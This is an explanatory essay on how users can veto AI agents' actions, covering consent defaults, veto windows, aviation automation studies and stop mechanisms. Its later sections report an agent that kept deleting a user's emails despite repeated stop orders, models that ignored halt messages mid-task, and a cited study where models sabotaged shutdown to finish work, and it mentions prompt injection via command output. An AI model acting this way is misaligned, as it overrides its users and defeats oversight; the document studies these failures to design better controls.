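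Meta calls the decision "both incorrect and unlawful". In Belga News Agency's *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices*, Meta vice president Tim Lamb argues that a 2023 judgment of the EU's top court had allowed subscriptions as an alternative to consent. MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025) reports that Meta also argues in its appeal to the EU's General Court that the Commission assessed the ad-free option wrongly. This position has some merit. Advertising pays for the service, and a company that had to give everyone the same service whatever they refused could be unable to fund it.

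Meanwhile the fallback has changed twice.

| From | What Meta offered users who did not want fully personalised ads |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | A paid subscription without ads |
| November 2024 | Also a free version with less personalised ads, including some that users could not skip |
| January 2026 | A choice between sharing all their data and sharing less, with more limited personalisation |

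With its November 2024 version, Meta told users that less personal data would mean less interesting ads, and called this inevitable, which seems fair. But users who chose this version also got ad breaks that they could not skip for a few seconds, as Fortune (2024) reported. Unlike the less relevant ads, this wait did not follow from having less data. Meta decided to impose it on people who refused. Meta might answer that less relevant ads earn less, so it has to show them for longer. That is a reason to add the wait, but Meta still chose to add it and could have made it shorter.

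In *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the Commission welcomed the third version and said it would gather evidence on how many people used it. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, considers this version unlawful too. In *Meta's latest consent-for-ads model still unlawful according to consumer groups' analysis*, it objects that the wording and layout steer people towards full personalisation.

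The dispute over the fine was still open in mid-2026, so the courts had not yet settled whether a fee is an acceptable fallback under the Digital Markets Act. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reports that the General Court partly sided with Meta in June, but in a separate case about which of the company's services the Act covers. After that judgment, the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the fines of April 2025 were still under challenge.

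### What a refusal can cost the user of an agent

Users rarely pay a fee for refusing an agent's action, but they can lose out because of how the software handles the rest of the task. In the simplest case, refusing one step ends the whole task. Suppose an assistant rearranging a user's week announces that it will cancel a dinner. Losing the dinner is worth −15 to the user, and the other changes are worth +25. If a refusal cancels everything, the user compares +10 for accepting with 0 for refusing, and gives up the dinner. If a refusal removes only that step, the user keeps both the dinner and the +25. The user's preferences are equally clear in both cases, so the bundling alone leaves them 15 worse off.

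Users may also feel pressure to approve an action because refusing would mean losing finished work. For example, an agent that has spent forty minutes on a report may ask to email a colleague for a missing figure, and discard the draft if the user refuses. The user then has to accept an unwanted email or lose a draft they waited forty minutes for, even though it would be usable without the figure.

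An agent that asks late weakens the user's veto, because refusing has worse consequences as a deadline approaches. The client in the dinner example needs an answer by 3 pm. A user who refuses at 10 am has five hours to find another slot, but one who refuses at 2:50 pm will probably lose the call.

Finally, the agent may accept the refusal and ask again. If a user has an independent 90 percent chance of refusing each request, the chance that they refuse five in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Real users might become more stubborn or more tired with each request. In October 2025 the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines that restrict repeated consent requests by large platforms, as Digital Watch's *Public consultation* describes. A complete ban on asking again would be too strict for an agent, since the client may reply that only Thursday is possible,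 and the user would want to know. But the agent should then say what has changed.

### How software practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, provide the closest evidence on how the burden of refusing affects people who use agents at work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

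Deadlines came up repeatedly in the interviews. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, said, "I'm not going to read anything", and let the agent generate the code, then tested and shipped it. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

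These people were mostly explaining why they don't examine requests, a step that comes before refusing them, but in practice the two are hard to separate. Someone with three hours left has little reason to read a request carefully if they don't have time for the delay a refusal would cause. This would also explain why a more informative prompt might do little for a user in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically.

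The practitioners also cared about whether they could recover from a mistake. In the survey, 69.2 percent were less likely to allow an agent to delete files than to grant other permissions, and 23.4 percent said they would never allow it. 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2 percent were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment, where an error can do little damage. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the entire C drive, questions deletion requests, prefers to carry out justified deletions by hand, and relies on backups and on Git, which stores earlier versions of code. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a permission prompt state whether and how the user can undo the action.

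The figures come from volunteers describing their own habits, and 47.7 percent of them said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's testers did. The volunteers' stated preferences are more believable than their claims to read carefully, because those preferences match what people stand to lose.

Being able to undo an action reduces the harm of approving it by mistake, but doesn't change the consequences of refusing it. When a deadline is close and there is a good backup, it may make sense to approve the action now and repair any damage later, so the user loses little by not having a usable veto. The lack of a veto is a serious problem when the action is permanent and refusing it would also do the user significant harm, as with the dinner at ten to three. A developer with limited time should start with those cases.

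### Making it cheaper to refuse

One way to do this is to let the user edit a proposal before approving it. A yes-or-no prompt gives the agent the same monopoly over proposals that the school official has. The agent loses that monopoly if the user can change "cancel the dinner" to "ask the restaurant for 9 pm". On the line with the user's ideal at 0, suppose making the correction is as much of a nuisance as a result 0.5 away. The user will then never accept anything further away than 0.5, however bad the fallback is. Editing works only when the user knows what they want instead and the agent can do it.

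Another way to make refusing easier is to let the user refuse one step and keep the rest. The agent then has to know how much the user is refusing. "No" to cancelling a dinner could mean that this dinner matters, or that the agent should leave all evenings alone. Salerno and colleagues make the same distinction for code, between forbidding an agent to read a file of passwords and forbidding any approach that needs a password. One of their interviewees refused several requests, but the agent carried on by other means, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected those refusals. Two buttons, "Keep this dinner" and "Leave my evenings alone", would let the user show which they mean in one click.

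An agent's announcement shouldn't have many buttons. Nouwens and colleagues tested consent pop-ups that listed purposes or companies on the first page for people to accept or reject one by one. These lists lowered the rate of accepting everything by 9 to 20 percentage points, but only 17 of the 1,280 answers in the experiment chose a particular selection. Almost everyone accepted everything, rejected everything or submitted the settings as they found them. An assistant that presents a week's changes as thirty checkboxes will probably get much the same response.

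The user also has to be able to refuse one step without losing the rest of the plan. If the assistant has already promised a client Thursday evening, a user with dinner plans that night can't keep them and still accept the rest of the plan. An agent can avoid this by waiting for the user's answer before taking any step that commits other people.

Stating the alternative helps even when it does not change the fallback. Suppose the real fallback is 1 away from what the user wants, but the user thinks it equally likely to be 1 or 10 away. The average is 5.5, so they will accept a proposal up to 5.5 away when they should have refused anything beyond 1. The participants who feared that a website would stop working were in this position. The rewritten notice about the dinner has the same gap, because it doesn't say what will happen to the client call if the user refuses. It needs two more sentences:

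> If you keep the dinner, I will offer the client Friday at 8 am. The other changes to your week will stay as they are.

The agent still chooses which alternative to mention, and if it offered only 6 am on Sunday, it would again be controlling the user's options. Letting the user suggest another time guards against that.

Perhaps the easiest change is for the agent to save the draft report or the state of the code before asking, so that a user who refuses can return to that point. The agent can also ask sooner. Salerno and colleagues mention a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than everything at the end, because an early error can spread and force a restart. That study measured only what people preferred, and asking more often brings back approval fatigue. A question is most likely to be worth the interruption just before the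 agent builds a lot of further work on one assumption.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off if the official may raise some money without their approval, because a no vote then leaves them with a modest budget and the official can no longer threaten them with closed schools. Similarly, letting an assistant take a harmless step without asking, such as placing a free, cancellable hold on Friday at 8 am, makes it easier for the user to refuse the harmful one.

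### When refusing has to end the task

Some tasks can be done only one way. A user who wants a particular concert ticket but won't pay the only seller's price can't have it. An agent can't check a bank balance if the user withholds the password it needs to log in. The user still has a real veto in these cases, even though refusing means giving up what the action would have brought, because no design can remove that loss.

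The developer can still avoid making refusal harder than it has to be. If a trip can't go ahead without the user's passport number, the agent should ask for it at the start, when a user who would rather not share it can still book through a travel agent. If the agent asks after two hours of planning, with fares rising, the user loses much more by refusing. If the task has to stop, the user should keep the itinerary the agent has already worked out.

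The agent may also be wrong that there is no other option. A user who reads "I can't continue without cancelling the dinner" can't easily check this, and a false claim can pressure them to agree as much as a true one. The agent should therefore tell the user what it has tried. "The client can't do any other time this week" is enough if the client has said so. If the agent has only checked the user's calendar, it should ask the client about other times before asking the user to give up the dinner.

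## What happens when the user does not answer

In the rewritten notice about Thursday's dinner, the assistant tells the user that it will keep the booking if it hears nothing by 3 pm. The developer could have chosen the opposite silence rule, under which the assistant cancels the booking if the user doesn't reply in time. The choice of rule changes the outcome only for users who miss the deadline.

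Let p be the chance that the user answers in time, and suppose that everyone who answers does so correctly. In the original dinner example, cancelling without an answer brings an expected benefit of 9 and an expected harm of 20. If silence means "go", the arrangement is worth 9 − 20(1 − p). If silence means "wait", the assistant never cancels without a yes, and the arrangement is worth 9p. The advantage of "go" over "wait" is therefore

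(1 − p) × E[U],

where E[U], the average value of acting without an answer, is −11. The fewer users answer, the more the silence rule matters. "Go" is the better rule only if acting blindly beats not acting at all, which it doesn't here. In the version where the −200 outcome happens once in a hundred times, E[U] is +7.9. If only 15 percent of users answer, "go" is then better by 6.7 per action.

### What people do with a default

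A default is what happens when a person makes no choice. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees who had to sign up for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, with employees hired later, who were enrolled automatically unless they opted out. Participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment. Many of the later employees also kept the default contribution rate and fund, a combination few of the earlier employees had picked.

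Madrian and Shea attribute employees' tendency to keep the default partly to inertia and partly to their taking it as investment advice. A user who trusts an agent may likewise take "I am cancelling your Thursday booking" as a recommendation and let it pass. Their silence is then not an independent check, because it relies on the agent's judgement.

Whether people respond to a message can depend on where it appears. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce website. In one experiment, the same notice, with equally prominent buttons for accepting and declining, appeared in one of six positions. It got a response from 37.1 percent of visitors when it was in the bottom left corner and 2.9 percent when it was a narrow bar across the top. Utz and colleagues think the notice in the corner was more likely to cover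 text people wanted to read. Most visitors left the site within ten seconds, which lowers both response rates but doesn't explain the difference. Moving the notice from the corner to the top would raise the share of visitors whose outcome depends on how the system treats silence from 63 to 97 percent. A developer makes a similar choice when deciding whether an agent's announcement appears in an activity feed or over the user's work.

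Another of their experiments compared nine notices, which differed in the choices they offered and in how strongly they steered people towards accepting. Four of the nine were lists of checkboxes, which started out either ticked or empty. When every box was already ticked, about 30 percent of mobile visitors and 10 percent of desktop visitors accepted all tracking, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent when the boxes were empty. Many visitors ignored both versions. Among those who made a choice on the notices that grouped cookies by purpose, 83.6 percent accepted everything when the boxes started out ticked, and 0.2 percent when they started out empty. Data from a company that supplies cookie notices to 2,000 websites showed a similar difference, 98.8 percent against 5.6 percent. These people did click a button, but most left the boxes as they found them, so the acceptance rates don't measure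 how many visitors want tracking.

Some people also wrongly assumed that not answering meant refusing. In a survey by Utz and colleagues, 49 visitors said they had not responded to a website's cookie notice. Of these, 20 had not seen it, and others thought the site would set no cookies unless they answered. But more than a quarter of the notices that the researchers collected from popular European websites offered no choice and treated continued browsing as agreement. An agent's user could easily make the same mistake, so the agent's notice should state what happens if the user doesn't answer.

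People may keep agreeing even when the design no longer pushes them to. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) asked 228 people in the United Kingdom to judge the look of eight invented news websites. Each opened with a cookie request. The requests used different combinations of three features that favour agreement: a preselected "Agree", a coloured "Agree" button, and a refusal that took an extra step. Participants agreed to 93.8 percent of the requests. None of the three features clearly affected how often they agreed, and most also agreed to the request that had none of them.

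In a second experiment, with 255 different people, the same features favoured refusal, and agreement fell to 53.2 percent. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that people would choose it. The features therefore do affect choices, and Graßl and colleagues suspect that this didn't show in the first experiment because people had already learned to agree after years of cookie requests. Participants in the second experiment also misremembered 15.3 percent of their choices, compared with 2.6 percent in the first, so some of them had probably chosen without noticing whether they were agreeing or refusing.

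Factors other than habit may explain these results. In the first experiment, "Agree" was closer to the "Continue" button, and people who are paid to look at invented websites have little reason to protect their data. But if habit plays even a part, a developer can't make users attentive just by changing how the agent treats silence, because people who have let many announcements pass may also ignore the first message that requires their approval.

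Under European law, leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count as valid consent to cookies. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this in October 2019 in the Planet49 case, which concerned an online lottery whose entry form had such a box. When someone leaves the box alone, nobody can tell whether they agreed or never noticed it.

The ruling doesn't stop an agent from cancelling a dinner after ten minutes without a reply, but its reasoning applies to any log that records "no objection". Acting on silence can still be justified. Automatic pension enrolment would fail the court's test for consent, but it is defensible because most employees benefit from saving and anyone can leave. A developer whose agent acts on silence likewise needs to show that the expected benefit to the user is positive, rather than claim that the user agreed.

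### How long a veto window has to be

Suppose a user looks at messages at random moments, on average every m minutes. The chance that they look at least once during a veto window of w minutes is

1 − e^(−w/m).

With m = 30 minutes, the chance that a user looks within a five-minute window is 1 − e^(−5/30), or about 15 percent. A 95 percent chance requires a window of 30 × ln 20, or about 90 minutes. The table applies this calculation to the dinner, assuming that users who look in time always answer correctly.

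| Window | Chance the user looks in time | Value if silence means "go" | Value if silence means "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15% | −7.9 | +1.4 |
| 10 minutes | 28% | −5.3 | +2.6 |
| 24 minutes | 55% | 0 | +5.0 |
| 30 minutes | 63% | +1.6 | +5.7 |
| 90 minutes | 95% | +8.0 | +8.6 |

The ten-minute countdown in the first version of the dinner example is therefore too short for most users. It would have to last 24 minutes to be as good as keeping the agent away from bookings. Users also need time to read and decide. If that takes a minute, the five-minute window leaves only four minutes to notice the message, and the chance that a user responds in time falls to about 12 percent.

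A user who looks exactly every 30 minutes would see 17 percent of the announcements with a five-minute window and all of those with a 30-minute window. Real people check less regularly, often even less regularly than the formula assumes, because of meetings, flights and sleep. If announcements arrive evenly around the clock and the user sleeps for eight hours, they will see about 66 percent of them within a 90-minute window instead of 95 percent. An announcement sent at 11 pm, just as the user goes to bed, needs a window of nine and a half hours to have the same 95 percent chance of being seen. It would be simpler to stop the countdown while the user is asleep, or to set the deadline after the time they usually check their messages in the morning.

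If the phone buzzes, the user is more likely to see the announcement in time to object. Suppose the user looks at once in half of all cases and at a random time in the rest. The user will then see the announcement within the five-minute window 58 percent of the time. But buzzes interrupt people, and people who get too many turn them off.

Large numbers of notices cause problems even if the user doesn't get tired of reading them. Suppose an agent sends 200 announcements over a 16-hour day, each with a five-minute window for objecting. When the user looks, about six have arrived since the last time, but only about one is still open, and the agent has already acted on the rest. With 90-minute windows, nearly all of them would still be open, and the user would have a 95 percent chance of looking in time to stop any one action. But if the agent proposes ten unwanted actions at well-separated times,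 the chance of looking in time for all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

The formula also counts every message on a list as read once the user looks at the list. A user who reads one message in five, and never goes back to the others, will stop at most 20 percent of unwanted actions, however long the window is. A longer window helps people who are away but does little for people who are present and not paying attention. On the website that Utz and colleagues studied, 95 percent of the people who responded to an earlier cookie notice had done so within 30 seconds of arriving.

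### Waiting for a yes or waiting for a no

In aviation, "management by consent" means that a system acts only if a person approves, and "management by exception" means that it acts unless a person stops it. These are levels 5 and 6 on the levels-of-automation scale. Experiments comparing them have had mixed results.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had twelve people each supervise four simulated armed drones through two 30-minute missions, one with more changes of plan than the other. For three of the twelve, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this during a countdown of up to 30 seconds. The other nine themselves gave every order to arm or fire, with different amounts of help in planning.

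The group with the veto had the best scores in the busier mission, but it was reliably better than only one other group, whose planning aid had led people to keep rearranging the whole schedule. The veto group's drones also spent the least time waiting for attention. Eight times in the experiment, seven of them in the busier mission, a drone destroyed a target that headquarters had taken off the list partway through. According to the report's summary, the veto group made more of these errors, but the group with the least automation also did poorly. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and could hardly have been with three people in each group.

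Operators with the veto rated their workload about the same as everyone else did, and they answered side questions about as slowly as those with the least automation. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan think that these operators had to work hard to keep track of what the computer was about to do, even though they no longer had to give orders. Across all groups, operators' failure to notice that a drone needed them caused 63 percent of the drones' waiting time in the calmer mission and 72 percent in the busier one. In a related model from *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, this kind of delay cut an operator's capacity by 36 percent even under management by exception.

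Other drone experiments favour asking first. Reynolds (2009) reviews several in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), management by consent made missions more efficient and left operators with a better grasp of the situation. A 2004 study by Ruff and others linked management by exception to higher workload and poorer performance. Reynolds then tested both rules on 24 students of flying, air traffic control and human factors. There were no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness, but a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

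The studies may disagree because the tasks differ. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan automated a routine step with clear rules for people who had too much else to do. Acting on silence is most useful in those conditions. Reynolds also cites a finding that airline pilots generally prefer automation that waits for their consent, but prefer automation that acts unless they veto it when they are busy, short of time or facing a complex task. That preference is understandable, but pilots are also least likely to notice something that needs a veto under those conditions.

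Asking users to approve an action does not guarantee a considered answer either. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out in the wrong way. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the difficulty of predicting its next action. A user makes much the same mistake by approving the cancellation of a dinner without knowing that the restaurant will then email four guests.

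It is also hard to know when to object during a long task. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, gave controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers invented incidents in a future system where aircraft choose their own routes and the controller steps in only when necessary. Stepping in early was hard to justify and added to the controller's work, but waiting meant taking over a situation that might already be getting worse. Having a computer flag the exceptions did not solve the problem, because it typically flagged them too early or too late. Someone watching an agent reorganise a week of meetings has the same choice, because there is little evidence of a mistake after the first email, but waiting until the tenth leaves ten people to write back to.

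### Two legislatures with a right to object

Some public institutions have had objection windows for decades, with professional staff to read the notices. In Britain, ministers make much of the detailed law through statutory instruments under the "negative procedure". An instrument stays law unless either House of Parliament votes to annul it within 40 days, not counting long recesses. Ministers make several hundred of these in a typical year. In October 1979, the House of Commons annulled one that would have ended price controls on paraffin. It annulled no others from then until the end of 2025. The House of Lords annulled one in February 2000, during a dispute over free postage for candidates in London's first mayoral election.

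Forty days is plenty of time to see a notice, so a short window can't explain the record. A member of the Commons who objects needs a debate and a vote, and the government controls most of the timetable. Instruments also usually take effect after about 21 days, so objecting may mean undoing a law people already follow.

In the United States, the president must notify Congress before offering a large foreign arms sale, normally 30 days ahead, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Up to the end of 2025, Congress had never stopped a sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding Ronald Reagan's veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 Congress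 passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Donald Trump vetoed them, and the Senate again failed to override.

A defender of these procedures can reply that successful objections are rare because governments adjust their proposals in advance, and there is good evidence for this. Reagan had already dropped Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the 1986 sale to win votes. By custom, administrations also show planned sales to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees before the formal notice, and have often delayed a sale for months while one of them objected. British ministers sometimes withdraw or replace an instrument after a parliamentary committee criticises it. Counting only annulments and blocked sales therefore understates the legislatures' influence.

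But much of that influence comes from outside the formal window. The administration usually waits for an answer after giving an early look at arms sales, so this step works more like an approval request. Ministers and presidents also expect someone to read the notice and challenge it. An agent might similarly learn to avoid proposals its user dislikes, so that the user rarely needs to object. But it can learn this only from users who read its notices and respond, so a low veto rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't show that anyone is paying attention.

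### Google's notice about Gemini

In June 2025 Google emailed Android users about a change that would take effect on 7 July for anyone who did nothing. Its assistant Gemini would be able to help them use Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and the phone's utilities whether or not they had switched on Gemini Apps Activity, the setting that lets Google keep a history of their chats.

Users could opt out by switching off the connection to each app in Gemini's settings, before or after 7 July, and connections already switched off stayed off. The technology site Ars Technica complained that the email gave no useful guidance on how to prevent the change. Google told critics that the change was good for users because people who kept their activity setting off could now ask Gemini to send a message or start a call without Google using their chats to improve its models.

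Google's argument is somewhat convincing. The notice concerned what Gemini could do, and Gemini would still send a message only when the user asked. The opt-out had no deadline, and two weeks is long enough for most people to open their email, though they may not read that particular one.

The case is weakest for people who had turned the activity setting off. Some of them may have thought this also kept Gemini away from their messages, and until July it had in practice kept these features off. Google was entitled to separate the two settings, but it could have left the app connections off for this group and invited people to turn them on. Instead, it treated their silence after an email as permission to change part of what their earlier choice did.

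### When silence may mean "go"

An agent may treat silence as permission when acting is better on average than not acting, and when the worst likely result is minor or the user can still reverse it after they next check their messages. The average must cover only users who don't answer, because they may differ from those who do. For example, a user who hasn't replied to a message about tonight's hotel may be on a flight there.

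An agent must wait for an answer when its action is permanent and could do serious harm, when the action commits other people, or when the user has previously said no. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on permissions for agents, contains the rule "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission." Under the slides' rules, an agent may read files and make local, reversible edits automatically. It may also make reversible changes to shared work as long as it notifies people. A person must approve the exact action before the agent sends email or publishes grades, and deleting data requires two people or a special emergency procedure.

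An emergency can justify making an exception and taking a permanent action without the user's answer, because waiting also does harm. An aircraft that starts its own descent when the cabin loses pressure is one example. The developer should decide in advance which emergencies count, because an agent that could declare an emergency itself could use any deadline as a reason to act.

| Proposed action | If the user doesn't answer |
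|---|---|
| Place a free, cancellable hold on Friday at 8 am | Go |
| Move old files to an archive folder | Go, and keep the originals in place for a week |
| Close a valve because a water sensor reports a flood | Go after a short countdown |
| Email the four dinner guests | Wait |
| Cancel the dinner | Wait |

Waiting can also do harm. If the user is on a plane until 4 pm, the assistant keeps the dinner and may lose the client call. It can reduce that risk without changing the dinner, for example by asking the client at 2:30 pm whether an answer by 5 pm would do. When neither acting nor waiting is a good option, the agent should look for a harmless step that keeps both possibilities open.

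An agent that waits also has to deal with late answers. In the UT Austin example, an approval expires after 15 minutes, and just before acting, the software checks again that nothing relevant has changed. The request itself needs an expiry time too. If the client gives up at 3 pm and the user sees the question and taps "yes" at 5 pm, an agent without these safeguards would cancel the dinner for a call that will no longer happen.

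## Whether a refusal stops the agent

Even a user who objects in time to the notice about Thursday's dinner loses the booking if the agent doesn't obey. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent several times to stop deleting her email, but it carried on.

### The deleted inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts without needing a prompt. After it had worked well for some weeks on a small inbox where little could go wrong, she pointed it at her main inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

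The agent started deleting anyway. A screenshot of the chat shows its commands as they ran. One had the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on the agent's keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. More commands appeared, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

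Yue found she couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed all the processes. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue afterward asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for her approval, and it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

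The screenshots show that the commands continued after Yue objected, but not why. Yue says her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the model can keep working. She says the summary left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records it as her account. The agent's admission neither confirms nor refutes her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction. The model could therefore agree that it had been told to wait even if the instruction was missing when it began deleting.

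Losing an earlier instruction to compaction would explain how the deletions began, but not why the three stop messages Yue sent afterwards failed. The messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have read them and carried on. A developer would need to know which happened, because faster delivery would fix only the first problem.

The agent announced each command by displaying it as it ran, but Yue had no real veto because refusing didn't stop the agent. The other four conditions were met: Yue saw the announcements, understood them well enough to object within a minute or so, had nothing to lose by refusing, and answered while there was still email to save.

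### What a stop has to do

A stop message first has to reach the agent. Yue's phone could send chat messages but not control the Mac mini, so she depended on the chat program to pass her messages on.

For a refusal to stop the agent, the agent has to read it before acting again. Agents usually work in a loop in which the model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next command. If the software delivers new messages only after the task is finished, a request to stop sent after the first deletion won't reach the model until all the deletions are done.

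A model that has read the message must also put it ahead of the task, which may have hundreds of emails left. Even then, the model's decision to stop may not stop commands that are already running. If "keep looping" described a command that repeated the deletions by itself, the model would also have had to end that command. Killing every process stopped the model and its commands, along with anything else the computer was doing.

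Finally, the refusal has to last. An agent that stops when told but resumes its plan the next morning has only postponed the deletions. TechBriefly reports that OpenClaw responded to the incident by writing itself a rule against such bulk actions, but that rule is only text the model is supposed to follow, like the instruction it had already broken. Training can help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept one model following them for longer. A developer can also store the refusal outside the conversation, so that it isn't lost when the conversation is summarized, and have the software check each command against it.

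Users often want to change a task, not end it. Someone who says "keep the dinner" still wants the rest of the week rearranged. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents built on six models during long tasks on simulated websites to add, revise or withdraw a requirement. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with what the user now wanted. An assistant with this weakness could agree to keep the dinner and then offer the client Thursday evening, because that was the next step in its old plan.

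### Asking the model to stop

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often models obey a server's message when they are free to ignore it. He wrote a standard message for servers to show agents, with a "deny" version that tells the agent to stay out and a "halt" version that tells it to stop partway through. In the deny test, an agent had to check a server's free disk space and saw the message when it connected. In the halt test, it had to run a health check that usually took about four commands, and the message arrived after the first or second. Both tasks only involved reading information.

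| Model | Stayed out after "deny" | Stopped after "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of 3 | not tested |

Llama-3.3-70B has only three results because it failed to take in the message in its other 17 runs. Among the models that took both tests, GPT-4o-mini always stayed out when told "no" before starting but never stopped once it had begun, while Gemini was the least likely to stay out and the only one that ever stopped. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent that respects a "no" at the start will respect one later. Munirathinam suggests that withdrawing is easy before an agent has begun, whereas stopping later competes with the drive to finish.

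The halt test also separated noticing from obeying. In 20 runs with the two OpenAI models, the halt stood at the end of a command's output, and the agent never mentioned it. In another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation. The agent mentioned it every time and still ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the check. Often it wrote its summary first and only then noted that someone had asked it to stop. As a formula,

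P(stops) = P(notices) × P(stops, given that it notices).

For Gemini this is 19/20 × 16/19, or 80 percent. For the OpenAI models it is 1 × 0, or zero, when the halt comes as a message. Making the stop more prominent can raise only the first factor, which is already 1 for the OpenAI models, so it would not have improved their result.

These rates may not apply to a user who types "stop". The health check was harmless, so a model had little reason to think that finishing it would hurt anyone. The halt was a formal notice from a server, and the user had said nothing. Ignoring instructions in a command's output is also partly sensible, because attackers hide instructions there to hijack agents. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B came out in 2024, and newer versions have since replaced every model in the table. The experiment still shows that obedience to a stop varies greatly between models,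 so developers have to measure it for the model they use.

Munirathinam cites a 2025 experiment in which Schlatter and others warned models partway through a task that their environment was about to shut down. Several models sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. One did so in up to 97 percent of the runs in which it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

It can also be unclear whose decision the agent should follow. In a smaller version of the deny test, the model's instructions included a statement that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four runs out of five, which Munirathinam thinks was arguably right, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still did not. A user's refusal can conflict in the same way with a developer's instruction to complete every task the agent starts. The user has no real veto if the agent stops only when the model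 resolves that conflict in the user's favour.

### Stopping the agent from outside

Alternatively, the software around the model can stop the agent. Munirathinam built a program that reads every command result before the model does and ends the loop as soon as it finds a halt signal, so the model never gets a turn in which it could decide to continue. He tested it on a simulated task with six models, 20 runs each. All 120 runs stopped with no further actions, and the program never triggered by mistake in 60 runs without a halt signal.

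When the same models could choose, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those 28. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent in the study, stopped in 8 of 100 runs. Across the 120 runs, the models took 195 actions after the halt.

The perfect score shows only that the mechanism worked with six real models, because the program necessarily ends the loop once it detects a halt. Munirathinam himself says the score isn't a discovery about models. The advantage of this design is that a developer can check such a short program far more thoroughly than a model's judgement in the middle of a task.

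*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the same division. It calls for developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms "outside the agent's reasoning loop", where the agent can't tamper with them. It also recommends milder interventions, such as slowing, pausing or redirecting the agent without ending the whole task. A user who would lose an afternoon's work by shutting the agent down will wait until they are sure that something is wrong, but they can pause it on a suspicion because they would lose little by doing so.

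A stop button on Yue's phone that ended OpenClaw's loop directly would have worked whether or not the model read her messages. Better still, the software could have given the agent read-only access to her inbox until she approved a list of deletions. The software would then have enforced her instruction to wait, even if a summary of the conversation left it out.

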